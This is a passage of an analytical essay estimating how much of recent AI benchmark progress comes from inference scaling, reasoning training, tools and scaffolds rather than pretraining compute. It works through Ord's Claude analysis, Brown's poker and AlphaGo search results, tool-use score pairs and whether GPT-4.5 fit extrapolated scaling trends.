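Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) makes the correction for the same two models, using Epoch AI's data. Ord plots benchmark scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic scale, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie close to a straight line. He extends this line to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used, where that model scores slightly below it. This gap is his estimate of what training adds when both models use the same number of tokens, and he attributes the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

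The table gives his results in percentage points. The last two columns convert them into compute-equivalent gains using the slopes of Epoch AI's trends across developers, which are 17 points per tenfold increase in compute on MATH Level 5 and 12 on GPQA Diamond.

| Benchmark | Training, at equal tokens | Longer thinking | Share from thinking | Gain at equal tokens | Gain with long thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
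| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 2.3 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 5.6 | 100 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | – | – |

So the same model could have a gain of 2.3 or of 100 on the same benchmark, depending on how long it thinks.

Most of the large difference between Ord's result and an even split comes from which points are counted as training. On MATH Level 5, the 28 points came from chains of thought up to 30 times as long, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, writing 2 to 3 times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking should then score 12 to 15 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is 35% to 44% of the whole improvement. Ho and Berg count all 12 to 15 points as training, while Ord counts only 6.

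The small numbers in the second column are imprecise because Ord had to extend his line to fewer tokens than Claude 3.7 Sonnet ever used, and because 4 points on Mock AIME is less than two problems. When Ord fitted S-shaped curves to Mock AIME instead of a straight line, training still gave a much smaller boost than longer thinking did.

### Whether training or thinking deserves the credit

In Ord's account, reasoning training mattered because it taught the model to make productive use of chains of thought 30 times as long, and the extra length then produced most of the gain. Neither analysis of Claude shows how a plain model would do with the same number of tokens.

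OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o give a partial answer. On GPQA, taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o closed only about a fifth of the gap between it and o1 with a single answer. Voting is a crude way to use more tokens. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, says in the 2026 lecture *RL for LLMs* that voting stops helping before 100 samples.

If Claude behaves like GPT-4o here, training or thinking alone adds a little, and the two together add a lot. The split then depends on which one the researcher counts first, and neither order is more correct. On GPQA, thinking gets about a fifth of the credit if it is counted first, as in the GPT-4o comparison, and nearly two-thirds if training is counted first, as in Ord's comparison.

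The gain from thinking longer also depends on the base model. In the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Brown said that a pretrained model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, and that reasoning training on GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing. If so, the gain from a given number of tokens grows with C, at least at first.

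Brown also said in that interview that newer reasoning models do more with the same thinking time, a point he considers underappreciated. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a related objection to Ord. Longer tasks need more tokens for the same reason that they take a person more hours. Redwood therefore counts a gain as inference scaling (Ord's term for spending more compute on each answer) only if the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would cost. If a new model performs better at the same low fraction, the improvement came from something other than inference scaling.

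This is a good reason not to extend Ord's conclusion to later models that take on longer tasks. It doesn't change his result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because a person's cost for solving a given MATH problem is the same whichever model attempts it. Using thirty times the tokens on the same problem is inference scaling by either definition.

### Twenty seconds of thought in poker

Brown has made a much larger claim about thinking time, based on his earlier work on poker. In his October 2024 TED talk, *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, he described Libratus, the program that beat top professionals in 2017. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that letting a bot think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

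His 2026 lecture includes a plot of scaling in "a medium-sized poker game" and credits it to Brown and Sandholm (2017), *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. The paper's main text doesn't give a factor of 100,000, but its results show how such a factor could arise.

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many to solve. Poker researchers group similar hands into "buckets", solve the smaller game in advance, and have the program play from that solution, called a blueprint. The number of buckets corresponds to model size. Brown and Sandholm added search, in which the program stops partway through a hand and solves the rest again in much finer detail.

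They tested this in simplified games, where they could calculate a strategy's exploitability, which is how much worse it does against a perfect opponent than ideal play would. Exploitability is measured in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. For each game, the last column uses the search method that did best with 200 buckets.

| Game | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | Most buckets tested | 200 buckets with search |
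|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 (30,000) | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 (30,000) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 (20,000) | 113.3 |

In the two flop games, the smallest blueprint with search is almost as good as the largest blueprint without it. Interpolating between the measured blueprints on log-log axes gives gains of about 140 and 110, both within the measured range.

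In turn hold'em, the smallest blueprint (200 buckets) with search beats one with 100 times as many buckets by a wide margin, so the data support only a gain of more than 100 times. A power law fitted to the three blueprints reaches an exploitability of 113.3 at about 33 million buckets, or 165,000 times as many as the smallest blueprint, which is close to Brown's figure. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of buckets reaches the same exploitability at only about 1,900 times as many.

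Turn hold'em also has an upper limit, which language models lack. There are about 55 million distinct situations on the turn for each sequence of bets. A blueprint with that many buckets, 276,000 times as many as the smallest, would not need to group hands, and a full solution would have an exploitability near zero. The power law predicts an exploitability of 105 at that size, so the true curve must fall faster than the power law somewhere before that point. The gain is therefore below 276,000 and probably below 165,000.

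The factor of 100,000 is almost certainly an extrapolation, because the largest blueprints in these tests had only 100 or 150 times as many buckets as the smallest. Brown said in the same talk that he had scaled up his models by a factor of 100 in the first three years of his PhD. The measured gains of 110, 140 and more than 100 are impressive for a change made only during play. Latent Space's notes to the 2025 interview give a lower range of 1,000 to 10,000 for the general exchange rate between thinking and size.

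Poker results also don't transfer easily to language models, because a blueprint is a table of precomputed strategies rather than a neural network, and a bucket is not a unit of training compute. Even in poker, more thinking didn't always help. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, a search method without safety guarantees raised exploitability from 41 to 397, so its gain was below 1.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

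Brown's lecture gives a similar comparison from Go alongside the poker result. AlphaGo Zero (Google DeepMind, 2017) combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. The full system had an Elo rating of about 5,185, while its network without search had about 3,055. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. A gap of 2,130 points implies that the weaker player would win about one game in 200,000, so in practice the gap has to be measured through opponents of intermediate strength.

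Converting 2,130 points into compute requires knowing how many points the network alone gains when its size and training double. Search would be worth a factor of 100,000 here too if each doubling added about 130 points and kept doing so for nearly 17 doublings. At 200 points per doubling the factor would be about 1,600, and at 100 points about 2.6 million. DeepMind measured the rating gap but trained no network remotely that large, so any such factor is an extrapolation, as it is in turn hold'em.

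AlphaGo Zero also used search in training, where search found stronger moves than the network chose alone and the network learned to predict them. Playing it without search doesn't undo that training, much as switching off extended thinking doesn't undo Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning training. A network trained without any search would probably be weaker, so adding search to both training and play would probably give a larger gain than adding it to play alone.

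### Stating the token budget

An estimate has to give the average number of tokens the enhanced model used per question to be interpretable. The token limit alone isn't enough, since models often stop well short of it. The estimate also has to give this average for the plain models on the baseline curve, because letting them write longer answers or vote would raise their scores and lower the gain.

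Readers also need to know whether the enhanced model's score was still rising at that budget. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, considers a score at fixed spending sufficient for most purposes if scores reliably level off at a fairly low cost. It considers such a score less useful if scores keep rising, which they often do. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results in March 2026 suggesting that models can do more on cybersecurity tasks than tests with modest compute limits show. When the score is still rising, a gain measured at one budget is a lower bound on the gain at larger budgets.

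Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, argues for replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute. The same can be done for gains. If n is the number of tokens Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses divided by the number Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses, then Ord's line and Epoch AI's slope for MATH Level 5 together give

gain ≈ 2.3 × n^1.1, for n up to about 30.

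By this formula, a gain of 10 requires about four times as many tokens as the plain model uses, and a gain of 100 requires about thirty times as many.

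## When is the gain undefined, and does tool use make it so?

Every gain so far depends on the assumption that some amount of pretraining would match the enhanced model's score. That assumption can fail for three reasons. The fitted curve may level off below the score. The plain models' scores may not rise with compute at all, in which case the calculation still returns a number, but a meaningless one. Or no plain model of any size may be able to do the task, because it requires running a program, information newer than the training data, or notes from an earlier session.

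Tool use mostly causes the last of these problems, and only on some tasks. Davidson and colleagues could still put lower bounds on the gains for Toolformer and WebGPT, because plain models can answer some of the same questions without a calculator or a browser.

### A curve that stops too low

On a logistic curve with a 75% ceiling, the gain is undefined for a model that scores 78%. Other curves through the same three scores gave gains from 14 to 54,000, so this result depends on the researcher's choice of curve. A larger pretrained model that scored 76% would refute the 75% ceiling. Until someone trains one, it is safer to report the lower bound from the largest plain model than to call the gain undefined.

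### Flat and falling baselines

If score plotted against the logarithm of compute is a straight line, the gain is 10^(d/b), where d is the number of points the enhancement adds and b is the number of points a plain model gains from ten times the compute. When b is near zero, small changes in b change the gain enormously. Suppose an enhancement adds 10 points, and a researcher estimates b from two plain models, one with ten times the compute of the other. If the larger model scores 5 points higher, the gain is 100. If it scores 1 point higher, the gain is 10 billion. If it scores 1 point lower, the gain is one ten-billionth. The enhancement adds 10 points in all three cases, and sampling error could easily account for the 2-point difference between the last two.

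Davidson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated baseline that stops improving, and warn that a high gain may show only that extra training compute doesn't help on that benchmark. Their second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting contains a real example. They drew a line through the scores of two models, with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used it to convert the smaller model's improvement from the prompting into a compute-equivalent gain. The last column, calculated from the published gains, shows how many points the prompting added for each point by which the larger model beat the smaller one when neither used it.

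| Benchmark | What it tests | Gain | Points from prompting per point from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 2 | 0.57 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| ARC (challenge) | school science, harder set | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| ARC (easy) | school science, easier set | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| TruthfulQA | resisting popular misconceptions | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| LogiQA | logical reasoning | 1.3 | 0.22 |
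| MMLU | knowledge of many academic subjects | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Aqua | algebra word problems | 0.05 | −2.5 |

Seven of the gains lie between 1 and 3.4, the ratio of the two models' sizes, so they are interpolations between measured scores. On Aqua the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, and the prompting added 2.5 times as many points as the larger model lost. If the larger model had been ahead by the same margin, the gain would have been 20 instead of 0.05.

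Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gain on Aqua would be larger for larger models, since chain of thought helped the 175-billion-parameter model a great deal. That may be true, but nobody can convert the benefit into compute without a larger plain model that does better than the 175-billion one.

The lower-bound rule fails on Aqua, as it did on Toolformer's date questions, because the smaller plain model already beats the larger one. When plain scores fall with size, the formula can even make a harmful technique look good. If the larger plain model scores 2 points below the smaller one, and the technique lowers the smaller one's score by 4 points, then d and b are both negative, their ratio is positive, and the formula gives a gain well above 1.

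A baseline that rises slowly is harder to spot than one that falls. Epoch AI observes that plain models have progressed fairly slowly on Mock AIME, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times its gain on GPQA. Some of that factor probably comes from the slow-rising baseline. Davidson and colleagues think researchers can find the worst cases by experiment, then correct or exclude them. Where the baseline's slope is too small to distinguish from zero, only the rise in points is worth publishing.

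### Tasks that no bare model can do

A raw language model takes in text and returns text. A scaffold can turn it into an agent by running the code it writes, storing its notes, and feeding the results back to it. Davidson and colleagues argue that it is wrong to compare a small agent with a larger raw model on tasks that require these abilities, because no raw model could do those tasks. They describe several agents without estimating a gain, including one that plays Minecraft and saves the skills it learns as code, and one that plans chemical syntheses and sends instructions to a liquid-handling robot.

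The argument is clearly right when success means changing something in the world. OSWorld 2.0, for example, has 108 tasks on a live Ubuntu computer, which the model operates through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. A model with no connection to the machine would score zero even with a million times as much training.

The argument is weaker for code execution, which Davidson and colleagues include in their list. A program's output follows from its code and inputs, so a model can in principle work it out by writing down each step. They cite research in which a "scratchpad" for intermediate results helped a model simulate code. Their gain of more than 10 for the LATS agent comes from HumanEval, where LATS tests its code and plain GPT-4 just writes an answer. Both attempt the same problems, so the comparison works.

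So the test has to apply to the task rather than the tool. If the prompt and training data determine the answer, a large enough model might produce it. If the answer depends on information in neither, such as today's date, even a perfect model can only guess, and the true baseline curve has a ceiling at the score that good guessing would get. A researcher can establish that this ceiling exists by looking at the questions, without fitting a curve.

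### Is "infinite" an acceptable answer?

Gundlach and colleagues define C′ as the smallest amount of compute at which a plain model reaches the enhanced model's score. When no such amount exists, the usual convention sets C′ to infinity, which makes the gain mathematically infinite.

An infinite gain is a poor measurement, though. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, of which 60 depend on knowledge in the training data and 40 on live information. A plain model answers 45 correctly, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 until the score reaches 60, where it stays. If a search tool raises the score to 58, the gain is 10^(13/5), or about 400. Three more correct answers would make the gain infinite, and it would stay infinite for every higher score, up to 100.

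An infinite gain also makes any mean that includes it infinite, although the median stays finite if fewer than half the gains are infinite. The compute-saving gain doesn't help on tasks where plain models score zero. Any enhanced model, however small, scores at least zero, so the saving depends only on the size of the smallest enhanced model tested.

The evidence for an infinite gain has to come from the task. No series of training runs can show it, because a larger run might succeed where the last one failed. So neither a flat stretch of measured scores nor a fitted ceiling is enough to call a gain infinite. For a mixed benchmark like the invented one, a researcher would do better to split the questions, calculate a gain on the 60 that plain models can answer, and report the plain success rate on the other 40.

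### The same model with and without tools

Developers sometimes publish both scores for one model. In September 2026, Anthropic did so for several benchmarks in the system card (a long safety and capability document) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. R&D World (2026) collected similar pairs for earlier models from developers' documents. The benchmarks are:

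- Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects. The tools are web search and code execution.
- Chartography, 100 tasks that involve reading specialised charts. The tools are a computing environment and a program for cropping images.
- BenchCAD, in which the model writes code for a three-dimensional part after seeing pictures of it. The score is the overlap between the two shapes. With tools, the model can run its code and look at the result.
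- GDP.pdf, 100 professional tasks based on long documents, with the same tools as Chartography.
- ArXivMath, 49 problems from recent mathematics papers.

The table gives scores in percent. The fifth column gives the highest score without tools reported for any model from the same developer, either in these documents or in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026.

| Model | Benchmark | Without tools | With tools | Best without tools | Could a gain be computed? |
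|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 41.4 | 52.2 | 41.4 | No, out of range |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8 | 57.9 | 60.9 | Yes, if the training compute were public |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 60.9 | 65.0 | 60.9 | No, out of range |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Chartography | 42.6 | 86.2 | 73.4 | No, out of range |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | BenchCAD | 43.7 | 84.3 | 43.7 | No, out of range |
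| Claude Fable 5.1 | GDP.pdf | 85.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 | Yes, about 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath | 91.3 | 93.9 | 91.3 | No, out of range |

Only the GDP.pdf result gives a value for the gain directly. Tools made almost no difference to Fable 5.1's score, so the gain is about 1 whatever the baseline curve looks like. Tools did help the older Fable 5, raising its score from 82.7% to 87.1%.

Opus 4.8 comes closest to allowing a normal calculation. With tools, it scores 57.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is between the scores of two other Claude models without tools, Mythos Preview (56.8%) and Mythos 5 (59.0%). The gain from tools would then lie between the ratios of those two models' training compute to Opus 4.8's, but Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of any of the three. The models also differ in their training methods, so they are only loosely a family.

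The remaining rows would need an extrapolation, and there is no baseline curve to extend. Extrapolating on ArXivMath would be pointless even with a baseline curve, because the two scores differ by 5 of 196 attempts. Anthropic ran each problem four times, and it can't rule out that some of the problems were in the training data.

Even a gap of several points may not reflect ability alone, because a model with web search might find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sites that discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts, and marked as wrong any answer that came from such a source.

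Many agent benchmarks have no pair of scores with and without tools. The same system card gives only one kind of score for OSWorld 2.0 and for Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose 66 tasks take place in a command-line environment, because the tasks can't be scored without an environment. OpenAI's published tables have a different gap. *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives Humanity's Last Exam only with tools (57.2%) and ScreenSpot-Pro, a test that involves using a computer, only without them (92.7%), so neither score can be used to calculate the gain from tools.

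The record from 2025 has the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI saw the largest gains from its deep research agent, released that February, on the chemistry, mathematics, and humanities and social sciences questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The agent combined a newer model with browsing, so the improvement came from both.

### Which tools only replace scale?

On Humanity's Last Exam, tools seem to supply much the same thing as a better model. They added 10.8 points for GPT-5.5, 8.1 for Opus 4.8, 5.5 for Mythos 5 and 4.1 for Fable 5.1. The models that scored higher without tools gained less from them, and Mythos 5 without tools beats Opus 4.8 with them. Some of the decline in gains may only mean that searching doesn't help with the questions the stronger models still miss. Still, none of these scores suggests that tools give a model abilities it couldn't get otherwise.

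Chartography supports the same conclusion, even though tools double Fable 5.1's score. The image already contains everything the model needs, and cropping only makes it easier to read. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% without tools, against 44.8% for Fable 5.1 on the same page (slightly above the system card's figure). Fable 5.2 thus closed most of the gap to Fable 5.1's 86.2% with tools within about two months. Anthropic doesn't disclose what changed between the two models, so it's unclear whether more pretraining compute was responsible.

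Tools most clearly replace scale in arithmetic and factual recall, both of which improve as plain models get larger. RETRO supplies facts by adding a search mechanism to a pretrained model, so that the model can consult passages similar to the text it is predicting. Davidson and colleagues, who also analysed RETRO, took the sizes of the plain models, from 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters, as proportional to their training compute. On Wikitext103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, every model with retrieval beat every plain one, which gives a gain of more than 43, the largest bound these models allow. On a broader collection of web text the bounds were 8 and 17, and on two other tests there was almost no improvement. A gain above 43 is large but still finite, since a bigger plain model memorises more.

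Code execution falls in between. A bigger model can do more of a calculation correctly without running code, but it can't write out a billion program steps in an answer of any practical length. More pretraining doesn't remove that limit.

Training a model on the same data with more compute cannot give it current information or the contents of a private file. A newer model may know about last month's events, but only because its training data are newer.

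It is less clear whether stored memory makes the gain undefined. A model doesn't need notes if it can read a whole project at once, but when the text is too long, it loses whatever it didn't save. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier sessions when this happens. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it tested the effect of such notes by having models play the card game Slay the Spire. Access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. A larger model without files might play better in any one game, but it couldn't remember the previous ones.

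Better models can also make a scaffold unnecessary. Earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even when Anthropic's software gave them extra tools. Fable 5 finished it from raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. In 2025 a researcher might well have listed those aids among the things that scale could not replace. Fable 5 still needed an interface to show it the screen and pass on its moves.

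### Comparing one scaffold with another

Davidson and colleagues propose a way round the zero score of bare models, which is to compare two agents. If h₁(C) is the score of a model with a basic scaffold and h₂(C) its score with a better one, then

gain = h₁⁻¹(h₂(C)) / C.

The basic scaffold replaces the bare model as the baseline. Suppose it scores 10%, 20% and 30% with models trained on 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and the better scaffold raises the smallest model's score to 22%. The gain is then 10^1.2, or about 16, which is within the measured range. The estimate of 4,800 for LATS uses the same method, with both the starting score and the slope taken from the simpler ReAct agent, but it is extrapolated.

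The method requires testing several sizes of one model family in the same scaffold, and Davidson and colleagues found little such data in 2023. They suggested building better benchmarks for agents. Many agent benchmarks now exist, but developers usually test one or two new models on them and don't disclose the models' compute.

Anthropic compared three scaffolds for Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, where an agent receives a compiled program with its documentation and has to rebuild source code that behaves the same way. The scaffolds were a single agent, a team of five equal agents, and a lead agent that could create helpers whenever it wanted. The team reached a score of 0.6 in half the time the single agent took. The lead agent with helpers was slower than the team but achieved the highest final score. Both multi-agent scaffolds could use more tokens than the single agent for the same score.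 All three runs used the same model, so they give no slope of score against training compute with which to convert the higher score into a compute-equivalent gain. The only gain they give is the team's factor of 2 in time.

A scaffold's gain also depends on how good the baseline scaffold is. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores 67.1% on OfficeQA Pro, a test on old US Treasury documents, when it receives the documents as extracted text. Databricks, which created the test, measured 57.9% for Fable 5, the same underlying model, when it read them as images. Using the weaker setup as the baseline would add about 9 points to any new scaffold's gain.

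The gain between scaffolds can also change quickly with the model. Pokémon aids that mattered to one generation were not essential for the next, while stored notes helped the stronger model more. A basic scaffold can also score zero. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of four agent designs, all of which failed the harder tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. On those tasks, the gain between any two designs was undefined, as was the gain over a bare model.

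### Not enough text for the hypothetical run

Even if the task is possible and the curve keeps rising, the model that the gain refers to may be impossible to train, because a larger run needs more text and there may not be enough. Davidson and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the compute in FLOP. The table shows the result for two real runs and two of the hypothetical runs implied by earlier estimates.

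| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 9 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 45 trillion |
| Plain model matching o1, at a gain of 170 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 160 trillion |
| Plain model matching Minerva 8B with voting | 4.5 × 10^28 | 420 trillion |

The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold gain requires ten times the text. By the same rule, a plain model matching o1 would need less than four times as much text as Grok 4. Epoch AI's warning about fictional runs concerns runs many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4. It doesn't rule out a plain model that matches o1, but it makes the larger extrapolations hard to take literally.

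A developer that runs out of text can still train a bigger model on the same text. Under the Chinchilla formula this achieves little, because a bigger model reduces only one of the formula's two error terms and leaves the one for text unchanged. Suppose a developer starts from a run with the best balance of model size and text, then enlarges only the model. Matching a balanced run with 10 times the original compute takes about 24 times the original, and matching one with 20 times takes about 150 times. No model size can match a balanced run with 50 times the original compute, because the text term alone is larger than that run's two error terms combined.

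With a fixed supply of text, the baseline curve has a ceiling even if it would have none with unlimited text. Some gains that look merely out of range would therefore be undefined for any developer who tried to check them. The factor of 50 is rough because it comes from a law about predicting text, uses constants from older models, and assumes that developers don't learn to get more out of each token.

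They could also fill the gap with text written by existing models, but this could change the baseline curve. Developers already train on some text of this kind. Anthropic, for example, lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for Fable 5.1. If a model that reasons or uses tools wrote the extra text, the larger "plain" model would learn from the enhancement it is supposed to lack.

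## Have larger pretrained models confirmed the extended curves?

An extended baseline curve forecasts how a larger plain model would score, so training one tests the forecast. If the new model scores above the curve, plain models improve faster than the curve implies and the gains calculated from it are too large; if it scores below, the gains are too small. GPT-4.5 is the main public test. OpenAI trained it with roughly ten times GPT-4's compute and, according to OpenAI's release post, it "doesn't think before it responds".

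### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Trevor Chow, who writes as tmychow, first estimates GPT-4's compute in three ways and settles on 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens give about 2.2 × 10^25. Reports of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 days at a third of their top speed give 2 × 10^25. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 100, OpenAI's usual step between generations, gives 3 × 10^25. Chow then assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

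The evidence for the factor of ten is weaker. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* guesses at five times the parameters and twice the data, with large error bars. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several computing clusters. But in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025), Chen describes the order of magnitude as covering both compute and efficiency improvements, which would mean that raw compute rose less than tenfold.

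Epoch AI's much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, is unsafe to use here because it may have been inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated the compute of several models on its list that way, and it gives no separate basis for GPT-4.5's figure. If it used the same method for GPT-4.5, the model would lie on the trend by construction. The method is also imprecise, and in Epoch AI's own checks it missed the true compute by a factor of 2.2 on average.

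The range implied by OpenAI's chips and training time, 9 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, doesn't have this problem. Chow's figure is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

### The Llama 3 trend

Chow estimated what plain models gain from compute alone using Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months of 2024, so its methods had little time to improve, and compute should explain most of the differences in score. Chow fitted a relation between compute and score on each benchmark and extended it to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 was "on track with, if not beating" the trend.

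Chow shows this in charts, but a similar calculation is possible with Epoch AI's figures for five of the Llama models. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured Llama 3 at 30% (8 billion parameters) and 38% (70 billion), and Llama 3.1 at 25% (8 billion), 45% (70 billion) and 51% (405 billion). If the two 8-billion-parameter models used the same compute, a least-squares line through these scores rises by 13.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the same five models give a slope of 7.7 points. The table extends both lines to the low, middle and high estimates of GPT-4.5's compute.

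| Measure | Line at 9 × 10^25 | Line at 2.5 × 10^26 | Line at 4.2 × 10^26 | GPT-4.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 56 | 62 | 65 | 69.5 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 132.0 | 135.4 | 137.1 | 137.6 |

GPT-4.5 scores above the line in every column, which agrees with Chow. The margin on GPQA is less certain than it looks, because sampling error in the five Llama scores alone gives the middle forecast a standard error of about 4 points. On the index, the line's middle forecast falls inside Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4.5 (134.9 to 139.4).

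Grok 3 is a second test. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained it with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The Llama line gives 137.5 on the index at that compute, and Grok 3 scored 139.1. This test is weaker because xAI also offered a thinking mode for Grok 3, and Epoch AI's table doesn't specify which version the score belongs to.

These results count against any curve that levels off early. A GPQA curve with a ceiling below 70% cannot be right, since a plain pretrained model has now scored about that much. The results also count against very large gains. The Llama line reaches o1's 75.7% at about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, a gain of 67 times over Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, o1's probable base. If we shift the line up to pass through GPT-4.5, it reaches o1's score at about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the gain falls to 19.

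Part of that shift is unrelated to compute. GPT-4.5 came from a different developer, and its margin over the Llama line may reflect better data and training methods. The test also covers only a short stretch of the curve. GPT-4.5 is 6.6 times larger than the largest Llama model, while a hundredfold gain for o1 means matching a plain model 15 times larger than GPT-4.5.

### GPT-4.5 against the reasoning models

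In OpenAI's figures, reasoning training helped more than the extra pretraining on some benchmarks and less on others. Most of the scores below come from the GPT-4.5 release post. The o1 scores on GPQA and AIME come from the o1 post, and the scores on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, come from the GPT-4.5 system card, the safety document OpenAI (2025) published with the model. SimpleQA tests answers to short factual questions, MMMLU tests knowledge in many languages, and the two SWE benchmarks test software work.

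| Benchmark (% correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 74.4 | 87.3 |
| GPQA | 53.6 | 71.4 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7 | 38.0 | – | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 23.3 | 32.6 | – | 10.8 |
| MMMLU | 81.5 | 85.1 | – | 81.1 |
| SimpleQA | 38.2 | 62.5 | 47 | 15 |
| PersonQA | 28 | 78 | 55 | – |

On SimpleQA and PersonQA, o1 scores between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so its compute-equivalent gain must be smaller than the ratio of those two models' compute. On AIME and GPQA, o1 scores above GPT-4.5, so its gain must be larger than that ratio. The ratio is 6.6, using Chow's compute figure for GPT-4.5 and Epoch AI's for GPT-4o. The gain on GPQA is therefore more than about 7, which is compatible with Ho and Berg's estimate of 9 but doesn't establish a gain above ten.

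A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 converts each score into an estimated compute-equivalent gain. The table shows these gains for the same three estimates of GPT-4.5's compute.

| Benchmark | Gain if GPT-4.5 used 9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 | How the estimate is made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | interpolation |
| PersonQA | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 | interpolation |
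| GPQA | 3 | 12 | 24 | short extrapolation |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 88 | 300 | long extrapolation |

The gain is well below ten for factual recall at any plausible compute. It is probably well above ten for competition mathematics, although that estimate extends the line past GPT-4.5 by more than the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The GPQA estimate is close to ten and could fall on either side. All four estimates are likely to be somewhat low, because the calculation attributes GPT-4.5's entire lead over GPT-4o to compute, when some of it comes from changes in architecture and optimisation.

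The smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, gives a stronger bound. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its o-series models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and estimates that GPT-4o mini took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If o3-mini was built on GPT-4o mini, it beat GPT-4.5, a plain model with 25 to 250 times its pretraining compute, on AIME, GPQA and SWE-bench Verified. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5 and the highest for GPT-4o mini give a bound of 9. These bounds don't rely on a curve. GPT-4.5 also scored far above plain GPT-4o mini on GPQA, so the bound doesn't come from a benchmark where size makes no difference.

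As with o3, distillation is a weakness of this bound. If o3-mini learned from o1, or GPT-4o mini from GPT-4o, the bound would overstate the gain from reasoning training, though it would still correctly describe how little compute the small model itself needed.

### The dispute over the trend

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. The first version of its system card called it "not a frontier model" and ranked it below o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. Interconnects notes that OpenAI later removed the phrase. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude Sonnet and considered this a disaster.

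Chen took the opposite view on release day. Kantrowitz asked whether returns to scale were tailing off, and Chen replied that OpenAI was "seeing the same returns". He said that the company projects each model's performance from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected. OpenAI has not published those projections, and Chen had an obvious interest in giving that answer.

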